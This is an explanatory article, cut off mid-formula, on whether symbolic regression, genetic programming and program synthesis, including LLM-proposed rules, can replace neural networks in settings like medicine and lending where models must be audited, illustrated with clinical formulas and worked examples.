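# Can symbolic regression and evolved programs replace neural networks where oversight is mandatory?

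## What a symbolic model is and what overseers need from it

A symbolic model is a predictive model written entirely as a mathematical formula, a set of rules or a short program. A person can read it, and a computer can analyse it exactly. Neural networks and many other machine-learning systems are called black-box models because their computation is too large for a person to follow. The difference matters most where someone has a duty to check the model, as in medicine, lending, criminal justice and the control of machines. Whether symbolic models can replace black-box models in these areas depends on how accurate they are and on what an auditor (a regulator, an internal validator or an outside assessor) gains from reading them.

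A routine blood test shows the contrast. Doctors decide on cholesterol treatment partly by the level of LDL cholesterol, and laboratories often calculate that level from three other measurements. The Friedewald formula of 1972 does it like this, in mmol/L:

LDL = total cholesterol − HDL cholesterol − triglycerides / 2.2

According to *A Deep Neural Network for Estimating Low-Density Lipoprotein Cholesterol*, the last term estimates the cholesterol in another kind of particle, which Friedewald's group assumed to be proportional to triglycerides. A patient with total cholesterol of 5.2, HDL of 1.2 and triglycerides of 2.2 gets an LDL of 3.0. Chinese guidelines set cut-offs at 1.8, 2.6, 3.4 and 4.9, which puts this patient in the band from 2.6 to 3.4. An overseer can redo the subtraction, and can also find the formula's main fault without any patient data. It gives a negative LDL, which is impossible,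 whenever triglycerides exceed 2.2 times the difference between total and HDL cholesterol. If this patient's triglycerides were 11, for example, the result would be −1.0.

Xue, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Neural network model outperforms conventional equations in LDL cholesterol estimation*, trained a small neural network on the same three inputs. Ten units each multiply the inputs by learned weights, add a constant and pass the sum through a fixed S-shaped curve, and a final unit combines the ten results. The network has 51 learned numbers, none of which corresponds to anything in the blood. An overseer can run it on thousands of samples and count its errors, but can't tell from the 51 numbers where those errors lie.

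The network is more accurate than the Friedewald formula. On one of the hospital's two blood analysers, it put 87.5% of patients in the right treatment band, compared with 66.6% for the formula, and gave negative values for 0.01% of samples, compared with 0.48%. On the second analyser, the network put 83.4% of patients in the right band, compared with 75.6% for Friedewald and 82.5% for a newer equation, Martin/Hopkins. Some of the network's lead over Friedewald arises because it was trained on data from the same two analysers whose readings were the reference for the test, while nobody refitted the 1972 formula.

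An overseer needs an inherently interpretable model, one simple enough that its own text serves as the explanation. Being a formula is not enough, because a neural network can also be written as one. Xue and colleagues exported theirs as a formula that runs in a spreadsheet.

### Formulas that a computer finds

Friedewald's group worked out their formula by hand. Symbolic regression automates this work by searching for both the structure and the constants of a formula that fits data. *Towards symbolic regression for interpretable clinical decision scores* (Aldeia, Romano and colleagues, 2025) defines it in roughly this way. The usual search method, genetic programming, keeps a population of formulas or programs, varies them at random and retains the better ones. Program synthesis automatically constructs a program from examples, a specification or both. It often uses a domain-specific language,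 a small programming language with only the operations that one field needs. Language models, which are neural networks trained on text and code, can also write candidate programs.

La Cava, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *A flexible symbolic regression method for constructing interpretable clinical prediction models*, used a symbolic regression tool named FEAT to look for patients whose high blood pressure resists treatment. Aldeia, Herman and La Cava (2025), in *Iterative Learning of Computable Phenotypes for Treatment Resistant Hypertension using Large Language Models*, later printed the resulting model as code. A score starts at −3.96 and changes as follows:

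| Finding in the patient's record | Change in score |
|---|---|
| More than one visit while on three blood-pressure drugs | +1.33 |
| Mean systolic pressure of at least 128.64 mmHg | +0.95 |
| Median of more than 1.25 visits a year while on four or more drugs | +0.49 |
| More than 40 mentions of hypertension in the notes | +0.42 |
| Highest calcium reading of at least 10.15 mg/dL | +0.40 |
| Variation in yearly visits while on two drugs (standard deviation) | −0.52 × the variation |

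The score s becomes a probability through 1/(1 + e^−s), and La Cava and colleagues chose 0.40 as the threshold for flagging a patient.

Anyone can start auditing this model with the published text and a calculator. A patient who meets all five conditions and has no variation in visits scores −0.37, a probability of 0.41, which is the highest possible. A patient who lacks only the high calcium reading gets 0.32 and is not flagged. Yet La Cava and colleagues describe flagged patients who met only some of the conditions, and they report that the model caught 62% of true cases in a random held-out sample. The printed constants, as they stand, are inconsistent with these results. Perhaps the software rescaled an input before scoring.

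Studies measure the size of such models by counting operators, constants and variables, but they count differently, so sizes are comparable only within one study. La Cava and colleagues report a size of 11 for this model, while the later paper reports 44. *The Physics Behind ML-based Quark-Gluon Taggers* (2025) explains that in PySR, another symbolic regression tool, the expression 3x + a has a size of five.

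### Rival models and measures of accuracy

Besides neural networks, the usual black-box alternatives are collections of decision trees, each a branching series of yes-or-no questions. A random forest averages the predictions of many trees, each grown on a random sample of the data. Boosted trees are built in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. An additive model is easier to read because it adds up one curve per input (sometimes one per pair of inputs), and a person can look at each curve separately.

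The common measure for numerical outcomes is R², the share of the variation in the outcome that a model accounts for. If four patients have measured LDL of 2, 3, 3 and 4, the squared distances from the mean add up to 2. A model that predicts 2.2, 2.9, 3.1 and 3.8 has squared errors that add up to 0.10, so its R² is 1 − 0.10/2 = 0.95. *Integrating New Technologies in Lipidology* cites a study in which the Friedewald formula also had an R² of 0.95, while a random forest reached 0.982.

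Two measures apply to yes-or-no outcomes. AUROC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. AUPRC is the area under the curve of precision (the share of flagged cases that are truly positive) against recall (the share of positives that the model finds), and guessing gives the share of positives in the data. Suppose a model ranks ten patients by risk, and the two who are ill come second and fourth. The model correctly orders 13 of the 16 possible pairs of an ill and a healthy patient, so AUROC is 0.81. Precision is 1/2 at the first ill patient and 2/4 at the second, and their average, a common way to compute AUPRC, is 0.50. If the data had ten identical copies of each healthy patient, AUROC would still be 0.81, but AUPRC would drop to 0.09 because precision would be only 1/11 at the first ill patient and 2/22 at the second.

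This is why AUPRC is more informative when positives are rare, and why its values can't be compared directly across datasets. FEAT's models for resistant hypertension had a median AUPRC of 0.69 in cross-validation, where 11% of patients were positive, and the final model scored 0.78 on a test set where 24% were. The accuracy gap, the difference in held-out performance between the best black-box model and the best symbolic one, also depends on the measure used. On that test set, a random forest beat the final FEAT model by 0.03 in AUROC and by 0.12 in AUPRC. Neither AUROC nor AUPRC measures whether the predicted probabilities are accurate. Halving every probability would leave both unchanged, but a fixed threshold of 0.40 would then flag far fewer people.

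### Three senses of "interpretable"

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that papers called models interpretable without defining the term, and distinguished three meanings. A model is simulatable if a person can work through its whole computation from the inputs in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, constant and step has an intuitive meaning. It has algorithmic transparency if people understand its training procedure, for instance well enough to prove that training settles on a single solution.

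The Friedewald formula easily passes the simulation and decomposition tests. The hypertension score passes the simulation test, but its calcium term made sense only after La Cava and colleagues found that high calcium readings were associated with certain blood-pressure drugs. A patient person could work through the cholesterol network's 51 numbers by hand and still not know what any of them meant.

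*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) treats every simulatable model as decomposable and every decomposable model as algorithmically transparent. Symbolic regression does not fit that scheme. Its formulas can be easy to follow, but genetic programming searches at random, so two runs on the same data can return different ones. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi et al., 2026) instead sorts model types by their main strength, placing symbolic regression and decision trees under simulation and additive models under decomposition.

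A symbolic model can be too large to understand. Lipton points out that a long enough rule list or a deep enough decision tree is less transparent than a compact neural network. Even a short linear model can mislead; for example, the weight on flu vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age.

### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

The alternative to a readable model is a post-hoc explanation, in which a separate method gives an approximate account of a trained black-box model's output. SHAP, a popular method, divides a prediction into contributions from each input. A saliency map marks the parts of an image that most affected the result. A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the inputs that would have reversed the decision. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018)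 argues that none of these is adequate where the stakes are high, and gives five reasons.

Rudin's most important argument is that black boxes are often no more accurate to begin with. Rudin limits this claim to structured data with meaningful features, such as age or number of prior arrests. When Rudin's team predicted failures in New York's electrical grid, the accuracy of different algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team gained more by understanding the results and then repairing the data. Rudin also offers a reason to expect this elsewhere, presenting it as a plausibility argument. If many different models fit finite data about equally well (a "Rashomon set"), at least one of them is probably simple.

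Post-hoc explanations are also unfaithful. An explanation that matched the black box perfectly would make the black box unnecessary, so any useful explanation must be wrong somewhere, and nobody knows in advance where. It may even use different inputs from the black box. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions, with a linear model that included race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race, except through its correlation with age and criminal history. In a milder case, La Cava and colleagues computed SHAP values for one logistic regression in two accepted ways and got two different lists of leading features.

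An explanation can be correct but give too little information. Rudin shows two saliency maps for the same photograph of a dog that look nearly the same, although one is for the label "Siberian husky" and the other is for "transverse flute".

The remaining two reasons concern the people who use the model. A judge who cannot inspect COMPAS may not realise that it ignores the seriousness of the current charge, and so cannot adjust for it sensibly. Complicated models also make clerical mistakes more likely. COMPAS takes more than 130 inputs; if typists get 1% of entries wrong, about 73% of forms contain at least one error. This is an argument against long questionnaires more than opacity. By Rudin's account, COMPAS would probably be readable if its owner published it, so it is a black box because it is secret rather than because it is complex.

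Rudin proposes banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker version of the rule would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how well interpretable models do on the same task. Rudin concedes that a post-hoc explanation would have revealed that an X-ray network was using the word "portable" in the images, so such explanations do help find bugs. Rudin's interpretable models for images are also still neural networks, which compare parts of a picture with stored examples. The argument therefore supports interpretable models in general, and symbolic ones only where they are the interpretable models that work.

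### The reply from medicine

Rudin's other reasons for preferring interpretable models hardly need to be strong if those models are as accurate as the alternatives, but if they are less accurate, the reasons have to outweigh the harm to patients whom the weaker model misses. Some ethicists therefore call the preference for interpretable systems a possible "lethal prejudice". Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) respond to this charge in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*.

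The argument behind the charge rests partly on the fact that medicine already uses some treatments without knowing how they work. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew its mechanism, and lithium's is still uncertain. Theories that seemed to explain a treatment have also done harm. Surgeons preferred radical mastectomy because removing as much tissue as possible made sense, until trials showed that it did not save more lives. On this view, where causal knowledge is this patchy, careful testing is a better reason for trust than a good explanation. Regulators should therefore, on the same view, approve each system for a specific task on which it has proved accurate, test it in prospective trials against current care, and keep checking it afterwards.

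Lipton describes a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die. In the data they were, because hospitals treated them more aggressively. Defenders of readable models say a doctor must be able to see and remove such a rule. Critics reply that the prediction was correct for patients under existing care, and that the mistake would be using it to decide who needs care. A readable model may even encourage that mistake, since a visible association looks like a cause. That warning is fair, but the example still supports readable models, because held-out records from the same hospitals would have confirmed the asthma rule as accurate. A prospective trial might have caught the problem, at some risk to the patients in it, while someone reading the model could have caught it beforehand.

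Hatherley and colleagues add that clinicians may prefer an interpretable system to a more accurate black box. This preference alone gives designers a practical reason to build one, since an accurate tool doesn't help anyone if it isn't used. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a 2025 review of the debate, takes a middle position. It finds the case against autonomous black boxes compelling, but not the case against every medical system that lacks an explanation.

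### Different overseers, different needs

Part of the disagreement comes from treating oversight as one job. Regulators have to judge a model before it is used on most of the people it will affect, so they want test results and guarantees that hold for every possible input, such as a guarantee that an LDL cholesterol estimate is never negative. They may also care whether others can read the model. La Cava and colleagues note that the US Food and Drug Administration's proposed framework graded risk partly by whether clinicians can "independently review the basis" for a recommendation.

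An internal validator, who works for the hospital or bank but did not build the model, has the data and the code as well. The validator would add up the hypertension score and ask why it cannot exceed 0.41. Validators also have to approve the next version after retraining, so they benefit most from algorithmic transparency, which is where genetic programming is weakest.

A clinician at the bedside has a few minutes with each patient and often has information that the model lacks. La Cava and colleagues found that their formula wrongly flagged some patients with heart failure or chronic kidney disease, neither of which appears in the formula. A doctor who has read its six terms can see this omission and overrule the flag without a proof or the training code.

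A person affected by a decision wants a reason they can challenge or act on. Lipton argues that to contest a decision, people need reasoning that they could show to be false and a way to change the outcome if they do. Counterfactual explanations, such as "with $5,000 less debt you would have qualified", suggest a way to act, but Rudin objects that the easiest change differs between applicants and the lender does not know which change is easiest for each. The whole model does not have to be short to give an applicant a usable reason. Rudin describes a lending model with hundreds of separate grounds for refusal, in which a rejected applicant needs to see only the one she met, which is the exact reason for the decision.

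## How genetic programming searches for a formula

A validator who must approve a symbolic model and its retrained successor needs to know how the software found them. Most symbolic regression tools use genetic programming, which John Koza popularised in 1992, and follow the same basic loop. The software generates a population of random formulas, then repeatedly selects parents, recombines and alters them, fits the constants in the offspring and keeps the best formulas.

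Mean arterial pressure (MAP), the average pressure in the arteries over a heartbeat, makes a convenient example because the answer is known. Doctors estimate it from the systolic pressure S, the peak, and the diastolic pressure D, the low point:

MAP = 1/3 × S + 2/3 × D

A reading of 120 over 80 gives 40 + 53.3 = 93.3 mmHg. Aldeia and colleagues used this formula as one test of Brush, their symbolic regression tool. Suppose the software has to find the formula from data on only the following four patients.

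| Patient | S | D | MAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 80 | 93.3 |
| 2 | 150 | 90 | 110 |
| 3 | 90 | 60 | 70 |
| 4 | 160 | 70 | 100 |

### Trees and the first population

The software stores each formula as a tree. The MAP tree has a plus sign at the top, with two branches. Each branch leads to a multiplication sign with a constant and a variable below it: 1/3 and S on the left, 2/3 and D on the right. The computer works from the bottom up, multiplying first and adding last. The tree has seven nodes, counting each operator, constant and variable.

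Trees suit random search because the software can replace any branch with another and still have a valid formula. But the number of possible trees makes the search difficult. If the trees use the four arithmetic operators and each branch ends in S, D or an unspecified constant, there are 25,920 possible trees with seven nodes and about 46 billion with fifteen. With the 77 variables that Aldeia and colleagues gave Brush in their hospital tests, there are about 12 billion trees with just seven nodes.

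The first population is a random sample from this space. As Aldeia (2025), in *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression*, explains, current tools often use a generator that controls the size and depth of each tree, so that the search doesn't start with monsters. In its benchmark runs, Brush kept 1,000 formulas for 100 generations, which means that it tried roughly 100,000 in all. Two members of the first population for MAP might be:

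A = 0.5 × S + 30

B = 0.9 × D + 20

A and B each have five nodes. The usual measure of error is the mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between the predictions and the true values. It is 40.3 for A and 96.9 for B.

### Choosing the parents

The most common way to choose a parent is a tournament, in which the software draws a few formulas at random and picks the one with the lowest average error. A beats B whenever they are both drawn, even though B contains the diastolic pressure, which A lacks and the correct formula must include.

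Epsilon-lexicase selection can choose formulas like B because it compares errors one patient at a time. For each parent it needs, the software puts the patients in a random order. At the first patient, it discards every formula whose error exceeds the lowest error by more than a tolerance, ε. It repeats this with the remaining formulas on each subsequent patient until only one formula is left. If several remain after the last patient, it picks one at random. The standard ε is the median absolute deviation of the population's errors on that patient, a measure of their spread.

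With ε set to 1.5, suppose A's errors for the four patients are 3.3, 5, 5 and 10 mmHg, and B's are 1.3, 9, 4 and 17. B is selected if patient 1 comes first, and A if patient 2 or 4 does. If patient 3 comes first, both formulas stay in, and the selection depends on which patient comes next. B therefore becomes the parent one time in three, although its mean squared error is more than twice A's.

### Crossover, mutation and the fitting of constants

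Crossover swaps branches between two parent formulas. Suppose A is 0.5 × S + 30 and B is 0.9 × D + 20. If the software swaps the constant 30 in A with the branch 0.9 × D in B, the children are 0.5 × S + 0.9 × D and 30 + 20. Mutation changes a single formula. For example, replacing the 30 in A with the variable D gives 0.5 × S + D. Brush can also insert a node, delete one, or grow a new random branch.

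| Formula | Nodes | Error before fitting | Error after fitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 0.5 × S + 30 | 5 | 40.3 | 37.4 |
| B: 0.9 × D + 20 | 5 | 96.9 | 56.1 |
| Mutant: 0.5 × S + D | 5 | 2,232 | 18.8 |
| First child: 0.5 × S + 0.9 × D | 7 | 1,575 | 0 |
| Second child: 30 + 20 | 3 | 2,094 | 216.7 |

The first child has exactly the right structure, but its inherited constants make it far worse than either parent. A search that evaluated it at this point would almost certainly discard it. Early genetic programming had this weakness because its constants were random numbers that only mutation could change. According to Aldeia, leaving constants to evolution slows the search drastically and often produces poor values.

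Modern tools therefore fit the constants before they judge a formula. When the constants only multiply or add whole terms, ordinary least squares finds the best values in one calculation. For a × S + b × D, setting the derivatives of the squared error to zero gives two equations, whose coefficients are sums over the four patients (70,600 is the sum of S², for example):

70,600a + 39,700b = 50,000

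39,700a + 23,000b = 28,566.7

The solution is a = 1/3 and b = 2/3, and the error drops from 1,575 to zero.

A constant inside another function, as in e^(c × S), has no such direct solution. The usual tool is the Levenberg–Marquardt method, which starts from a guess, uses the derivatives of the errors to estimate which change in the constants would reduce the errors most, and takes a step in that direction. If the total error rises, the method rejects the step and tries a shorter one. If the error falls, it accepts the step and allows a longer one next. It can settle on values that are better than those nearby but not the best overall, so the result depends on the first guess.

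The second child illustrates a long-running complaint about crossover, that a random swap can easily leave a child worse than both parents. This happens because the swapped branches may have played different roles. Some tools have dropped crossover and use only mutation.

### Keeping formulas that are accurate or simple

The algorithm then selects the next generation from both parents and offspring. If it selected only for accuracy, formulas would keep growing, so most current tools also favor smaller formulas. One formula dominates another if it is at least as good in both error and size and better in at least one. The formulas that no other formula dominates make up the Pareto front.

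After fitting, the table's Pareto front has three members: the constant (3 nodes, error 216.7), the mutant (5 nodes, 18.8) and the first child (7 nodes, 0). The mutant dominates A because it is the same size and more accurate, and A dominates B. NSGA-II, a sorting method that Brush and many other tools use, fills the next generation with the whole front, then with the front of the remaining formulas, and so on until it is full. If the last front doesn't fit, NSGA-II first takes the formulas that have few close neighbours in error and size. With room for four formulas, B would drop out, but it has already passed on its diastolic term.

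Some tools measure complexity by giving each node a weight instead of just counting nodes, with higher weights for operators that people find hard to follow. Brush assigns 2 to a constant, 3 to a variable or a plus sign, 4 to a multiplication and 5 to a logarithm. The version of Brush that Aldeia and colleagues tested adds up the weights, which gives the MAP formula a complexity of 21. FEAT, the tool behind the hypertension score, multiplies each operator's weight by the total complexity of the branches below it, which would give 120 with the same weights. Taking the logarithm of the whole formula would raise Brush's total to 26 and FEAT's to 600. FEAT's rule therefore strongly discourages nested functions.

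The search also produces the same function in many forms. The second child is a long way to write 50, and D + (S − D)/3 is the MAP formula again, with seven nodes. Algebraic rules can catch such cases, but someone has to write the rules. Aldeia developed a method that takes less work and compares outputs. If a branch gives nearly the same numbers on the data as a smaller branch, the software replaces it with the smaller one. The two branches may give different results for patients unlike those in the data, so an auditor should test the simplified formula and not rely on tests of the original. Simplification can improve accuracy on new data because it removes code that had no effect in training. But some researchers argue that redundant code helps the search explore, and that simplifying too early could hinder it.

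The search ends with a front of formulas, and someone must choose one. By default, Brush picks the formula with the lowest error on validation data, a part of the training data that it sets aside. SymbolicRegression.jl, the search engine inside PySR, stores the most accurate formula it has seen at each level of complexity and can print the whole list. Another rule, description length, adds up the information needed to write down the formula and to record its remaining errors, then picks the formula with the lowest total. This rule favours short formulas when data are scarce and allows longer ones as data accumulate.

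The choice is easy in the four-patient example because the error reaches zero at seven nodes. Real data rarely have such a clear stopping point. An overseer would do well to ask for the whole front, since it shows how much accuracy the developer gave up for a shorter formula, or how much longer the formula became for the last gain in accuracy.

### PySR, Operon, FEAT and Brush

*Call for Action* (Aldeia, Cranmer and colleagues, 2025) summarises PySR as a loop of evolving, simplifying and optimising, which runs on several populations in parallel. Operon attaches a weight to every variable and fits all the weights by Levenberg–Marquardt. For MAP, it only has to find S + D, a tree with three nodes, because the fitting then sets the weights. Operon is among the most accurate symbolic tools, but its formulas often have more constants than they need.

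In FEAT, each member of the population is a set of small trees. A linear or logistic regression takes the trees' outputs as inputs and gives each tree a weight, with a penalty on large weights. For MAP, the trees S and D would be enough. In the hypertension score, too, each finding, such as a high calcium reading, is a small tree with its own weight.

Brush extends Operon's idea by allowing a weight on any node, which mutation can switch on or off. Its main novelty is a split node, which can stand anywhere in a formula:

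if f(x) > τ, use branch T; otherwise use branch F

The condition f(x) is either a single variable or a small formula that evolves like any other. Levenberg–Marquardt can't fit the threshold τ, because a tiny change in τ usually leaves every patient on the same side of it, so the error doesn't change. Brush therefore fits the constants inside the condition first, then finds τ by search, and then fits the rest of the formula with τ fixed, fitting each branch only to the patients who reach it.

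Aldeia and colleagues print the rule for the threshold as the τ that minimises

Var(l)/|l| + Var(r)/|r|

where l and r are the outcomes of the patients on the two sides of the split, and |l| and |r| are the numbers of patients. Their text, however, describes a plain sum of the two variances. On the four patients, with S as the condition, both versions put τ between 90 and 120, which separates patient 3 from the other three. They can disagree on larger datasets. Ordinary decision trees do the opposite of the printed rule and multiply each variance by the size of its group, so a validator should check which version the code uses. The split nodes do matter: on clinical scores built from cut-offs, Brush was much less accurate at flagging high-risk patients without them.

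### Searching without evolution

A pretrained transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, can learn from many formulas paired with data and then write a formula for a new dataset directly. E2E predicts the constants as well, while NeSymRes writes a skeleton and leaves the constants to a separate fitting step. Both can handle only a limited number of input variables and tend to produce formulas like those in their training data. Aldeia cites a 2025 comparison in which several pretrained models were not competitive and failed outside the range of their training data. The more promising systems were hybrids. In *Decomposable Neuro Symbolic Regression*, for example, Morales and Sheppard (2025) combine transformers with genetic algorithms and genetic programming, partly because they think most methods favor low error over finding the right equation.

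Exhaustive search tries every formula up to a given size. That size has to be small, as the counts above suggest, but within it the search misses no structure. *Exhaustive Symbolic Regression* (2022) used it to check PySR on a cosmology dataset. PySR found the true Pareto front up to complexity 6 and improved little after that. On a second dataset, generated from the bell curve of statistics, exhaustive search found a simple and very accurate formula with two constants that the other algorithms missed.

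Ortega, Muñoz Contreras and Trujillo (2026), in *Random Symbolic Boosting*, dispensed with parents and offspring altogether. Their method starts from a prediction of zero. In each round it generates a batch of random trees, computes the weighted sum of them that best matches the remaining errors r, and adds a fraction η of that sum, u, to the model. With ordinary least squares, the new errors obey

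‖r_new‖² = ‖r‖² − (2η − η²)‖u‖²

where ‖r‖² is the sum of the squared errors. The training error therefore falls in every round for any η between 0 and 2, provided that the random trees can account for some of it. At η = 0.1, a round removes 19% of the part they can account for. For their benchmark runs, Ortega and colleagues used ridge regression, which penalises large weights and to which the guarantee doesn't strictly apply.

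The method came third in R² on the 122 datasets of an established benchmark and first on the 60 that hold real-world data. But in a trial on six datasets, the version that Ortega and colleagues chose produced models with a median of 53,600 nodes, and even their most compact variant had 12,500. They call this the method's clearest limitation. Nobody can read a formula that long, which makes it unsuitable for oversight. Still, the result shows that a search can match the accuracy of careful evolution in under a second if the formula doesn't have to be short.

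### Where the search breaks down

Symbolic regression is NP-hard, so unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no method can find the best formula for every dataset in a time that stays manageable as the problems grow. Every practical tool instead looks for a good formula, and nobody can tell how far it is from the best one without an exhaustive search. When a developer reports that no short formula was accurate enough, the search may have missed one.

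Different random seeds also lead to different formulas. On physics equations without added noise, Brush reached an R² above 0.99 in an average of 84% of runs, and the failures reflect both hard equations and unlucky seeds. A validator can reproduce a run by fixing the seed, but that doesn't explain why another seed gives another model. Deterministic methods such as FFX avoid the problem. FFX builds a fixed list of candidate terms and selects among them by penalised regression, so the same data always yield the same formula.

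Finally, formulas tend to grow without becoming more accurate, which the field calls bloat. A term such as (S − S) × log D doesn't harm the predictions, and it can protect useful parts of a tree from mutation, so it survives unless something removes it. Simplification and penalties on size limit bloat but don't eliminate it. Aldeia suggests that formulas of more than about 10 or 20 nodes may already be hard to read. If a problem needs a longer formula, symbolic regression may not be worth using.

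### How the symbolic methods compare

*Call for Action* reports the results of the current (2025) edition of SRBench, the field's standard benchmark. It covers 25 symbolic methods, each run 30 times on each of 24 datasets. Half of the datasets are general regression problems and half come from physics and astronomy. Each method had up to six hours to tune its settings and one hour for the final training. In the earlier edition, 62 of the 122 general datasets were variations of a single artificial problem, according to *Alleviating Overfitting in Transformation-Interaction-Rational Symbolic Regression with Multi-Objective Optimization* (2025). The new edition limits such variants to a quarter of the general datasets and leaves out problems that were too easy to show differences between the methods.

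No method was best on every dataset. Brush, GP-GOMEA and GPZGD, all based on genetic programming, were among the leaders on the general problems, but some methods with poor overall results came first on particular datasets, as FFX did on one about apnoea. Most of the leaders fit their constants in a separate optimisation step, as one would expect from the MAP example. The overall curves use each method's best result from 30 runs, so someone who runs a tool once will probably get a worse result.

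The physics problems show that a short, accurate formula can still be wrong. One dataset has six rows, with the planets' distances from the sun and the lengths of their years. By Kepler's third law, the year grows with the distance to the power 1.5, without limit. The closest formula that any method found, on rescaled data, was

1.98 × tanh(0.66a − 0.56) + 0.78

where a is the distance. Its R² rounds to 1.00. But tanh levels off at 1, so the formula puts a ceiling on the length of a planet's year, however distant the planet. A reader who knows the function can see this at once, and a test on the six planets would not reveal it. Only one method recovered any of the known laws exactly, a relation between the brightness of certain stars and the period over which it varies. On the noisier datasets, some formulas beat the accepted law on accuracy, probably because they fitted the noise.

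A ranking of methods doesn't show whether even the best one is good. In *Pareto-Optimal Fronts for Benchmarking Symbolic Regression Algorithms*, Fong and Motani (2025) searched exhaustively through simple formulas for 34 SRBench datasets and published the best R² attainable at each length, up to a maximum. For short formulas, a validator can now compare a tool's output on these datasets with the best possible result instead of with other tools. Fong and Motani also tried eight numerical methods for fitting the constants, and the choice made very little difference. This is consistent with the SRBench results. Whether a tool fits its constants matters a great deal, but which standard optimiser it uses perhaps matters much less. Both studies tested only symbolic methods, so neither measures the accuracy gap between them and neural networks.

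## How programs are synthesised in restricted languages and by language models

The blood-pressure formula needed only arithmetic, but many decisions also depend on conditions, categories and dates, all of which programs can express. However, a general-purpose language such as Python can also express much that nobody wants in a medical or credit score, and it allows far too many programs to search. Program synthesis usually deals with both problems by searching in a domain-specific language instead.

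### A small language and its programs

*Iterative Genetic Improvement* (2022) describes a toy language with two inputs, here called a and b. Its grammar, the set of rules for building valid programs, takes only two lines:

number → 0, 1, a, b, number + number, number − number, or "if test then number else number"

test → number = number

One program in this language is "if a = b then 0 else a + b". As a tree, it has eight nodes.

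Suppose a synthesiser has to find this program from three examples: the inputs 2 and 2 give 0, 3 and 1 give 4, and 0 and 2 give 2. The simplest method is enumeration. The synthesiser tries the four programs with one node, then the 32 with three nodes, such as a + b, and continues through the larger sizes until a program reproduces all three examples. The smallest programs that do so have eight nodes, and they are the intended program and versions of it that swap a and b. The synthesiser needs at most 23,332 attempts to find one.

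The count is this low partly because the grammar treats numbers and tests as separate types. If any operator could take any argument, there would be 236,276 programs with up to eight nodes, including nonsense such as (a = b) + 1.

The choice of operators matters too. Removing subtraction, which the answer doesn't need, cuts the number of programs from 23,332 to 7,828, while adding multiplication raises it to 54,452. Without the conditional, the search would eventually arrive at 12 − a − 5b, written out as a long sum, which fits all three examples but gives 6 instead of 0 when both inputs are 1. Li and Polgreen (2023), in *Genetic Algorithms for Searching a Matrix of Metagrammars for Synthesis*, describe the general trade-off that too large a grammar slows the search, while too small a grammar may leave out the solution. They used a genetic algorithm to choose the grammar, and a leading synthesiser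 then solved more problems in less time.

Genetic programming can also search a restricted language. According to *Data types as a more ergonomic frontend for Grammar-Guided Genetic Programming* (2022), some tools exclude invalid programs from the search using a grammar supplied by the user, and others do so using type annotations. In the toy language, crossover could replace a + b with 0, since both are numbers, but not with a = b.

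A restricted grammar lets an overseer rule out some behaviours before reading any program. If the language has no operation that reads a patient's postcode, no program written in it can use the postcode, although a program might still use a correlated variable.

### A language for bedside checklists

In *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents*, Ruhrberg Estévez, Chiu and van der Schaar (2026) designed a language for the short checklists that doctors use at the bedside. Each rule is a yes-or-no statement worth one point, so doctors can add up the score without a calculator. A patient whose total reaches a threshold counts as high-risk. A rule may compare a measurement with a cut-off or a range, check for a category or a finding, use the ratio or difference of two measurements, count how many other rules hold, combine a few rules with "and" or "or", or describe a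 change over time. The language limits the number of rules and the depth of the combinations.

Their example predicts death among people with cystic fibrosis. It uses FEV1, the amount of air a person can force out in one second, as a percentage of the value expected for a healthy person.

| Rule | Points |
|---|---|
| FEV1 has fallen by at least 15% from its five-year best | 1 |
| FEV1 is 50% or less | 1 |
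| FEV1 is 30% or less | 1 |
| At least 15 days of intravenous antibiotics in hospital, or 20 at home | 1 |
| High risk | 2 or more |

A reader can simplify this checklist without any patient data. Anyone with an FEV1 of 30% or less also meets the 50% rule, so the checklist always classes them as high risk. Everyone else must meet two of the other three rules. But the checklist doesn't include the period over which it predicts death, and the paper gives that period as one year in one place and three years in another, so an auditor would have to ask which is correct.

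### Language models that propose code

With dozens of measurements, even this small language allows too many rules to enumerate, and a search with no medical knowledge will spend most of its time on pointless ones. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues therefore use a language model, but only to propose rules. Ordinary software checks each proposal against the grammar, tests it on patient data, removes near-duplicates and assembles the checklist.

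Many systems also send the results back to the language model, in a loop of proposing, running and revising. *ScaFE* (2026), in which the programs measure features of scar images, is a careful example. The software limits each program's time and memory, allows only approved libraries, and requires finite output that is always the same for the same input. If a program fails, the language model receives the type of failure and an error message. If it works, the model receives summary scores, but never individual patients' data. The model then repairs errors, keeps the useful features and rewrites the weak ones. Aldeia, Herman and La Cava used a similar loop with GPT-4o to write programs for resistant hypertension. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, adds selection from a population, as in genetic programming.

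The finished program runs without the language model, so an overseer only has to check the program. If a hospital instead asked the language model about each patient, the overseer would have to check the model itself.

### One round of CLIPPER

In *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data*, Kumar, Cohen and Cohen (2026) adapt SLIPPER, a rule-learning method from 1999. SLIPPER uses boosting, which means that after each new rule it gives more weight to the training cases that the rules so far get wrong. It finds each rule by a discrete search that adds and removes simple tests according to their statistics. The new method, CLIPPER, replaces this search with a language model and keeps almost everything else.

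In each round, the software draws up to 100 training cases, favouring those with the most weight, and puts them into the prompt as a table. The language model returns one rule, a short Python function that is true when a case passes several tests. The software runs the rule on all the training cases, not only the 100 in the prompt. It adds up the weights of the positive cases that the rule covers, p, and of the negative ones, q. The rule's own weight is

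α = ½ ln((p + ε)/(q + ε))

where ε is 1/(2n) for n training cases and prevents division by zero. Each covered case's weight D then changes to

D × e^(−yα)

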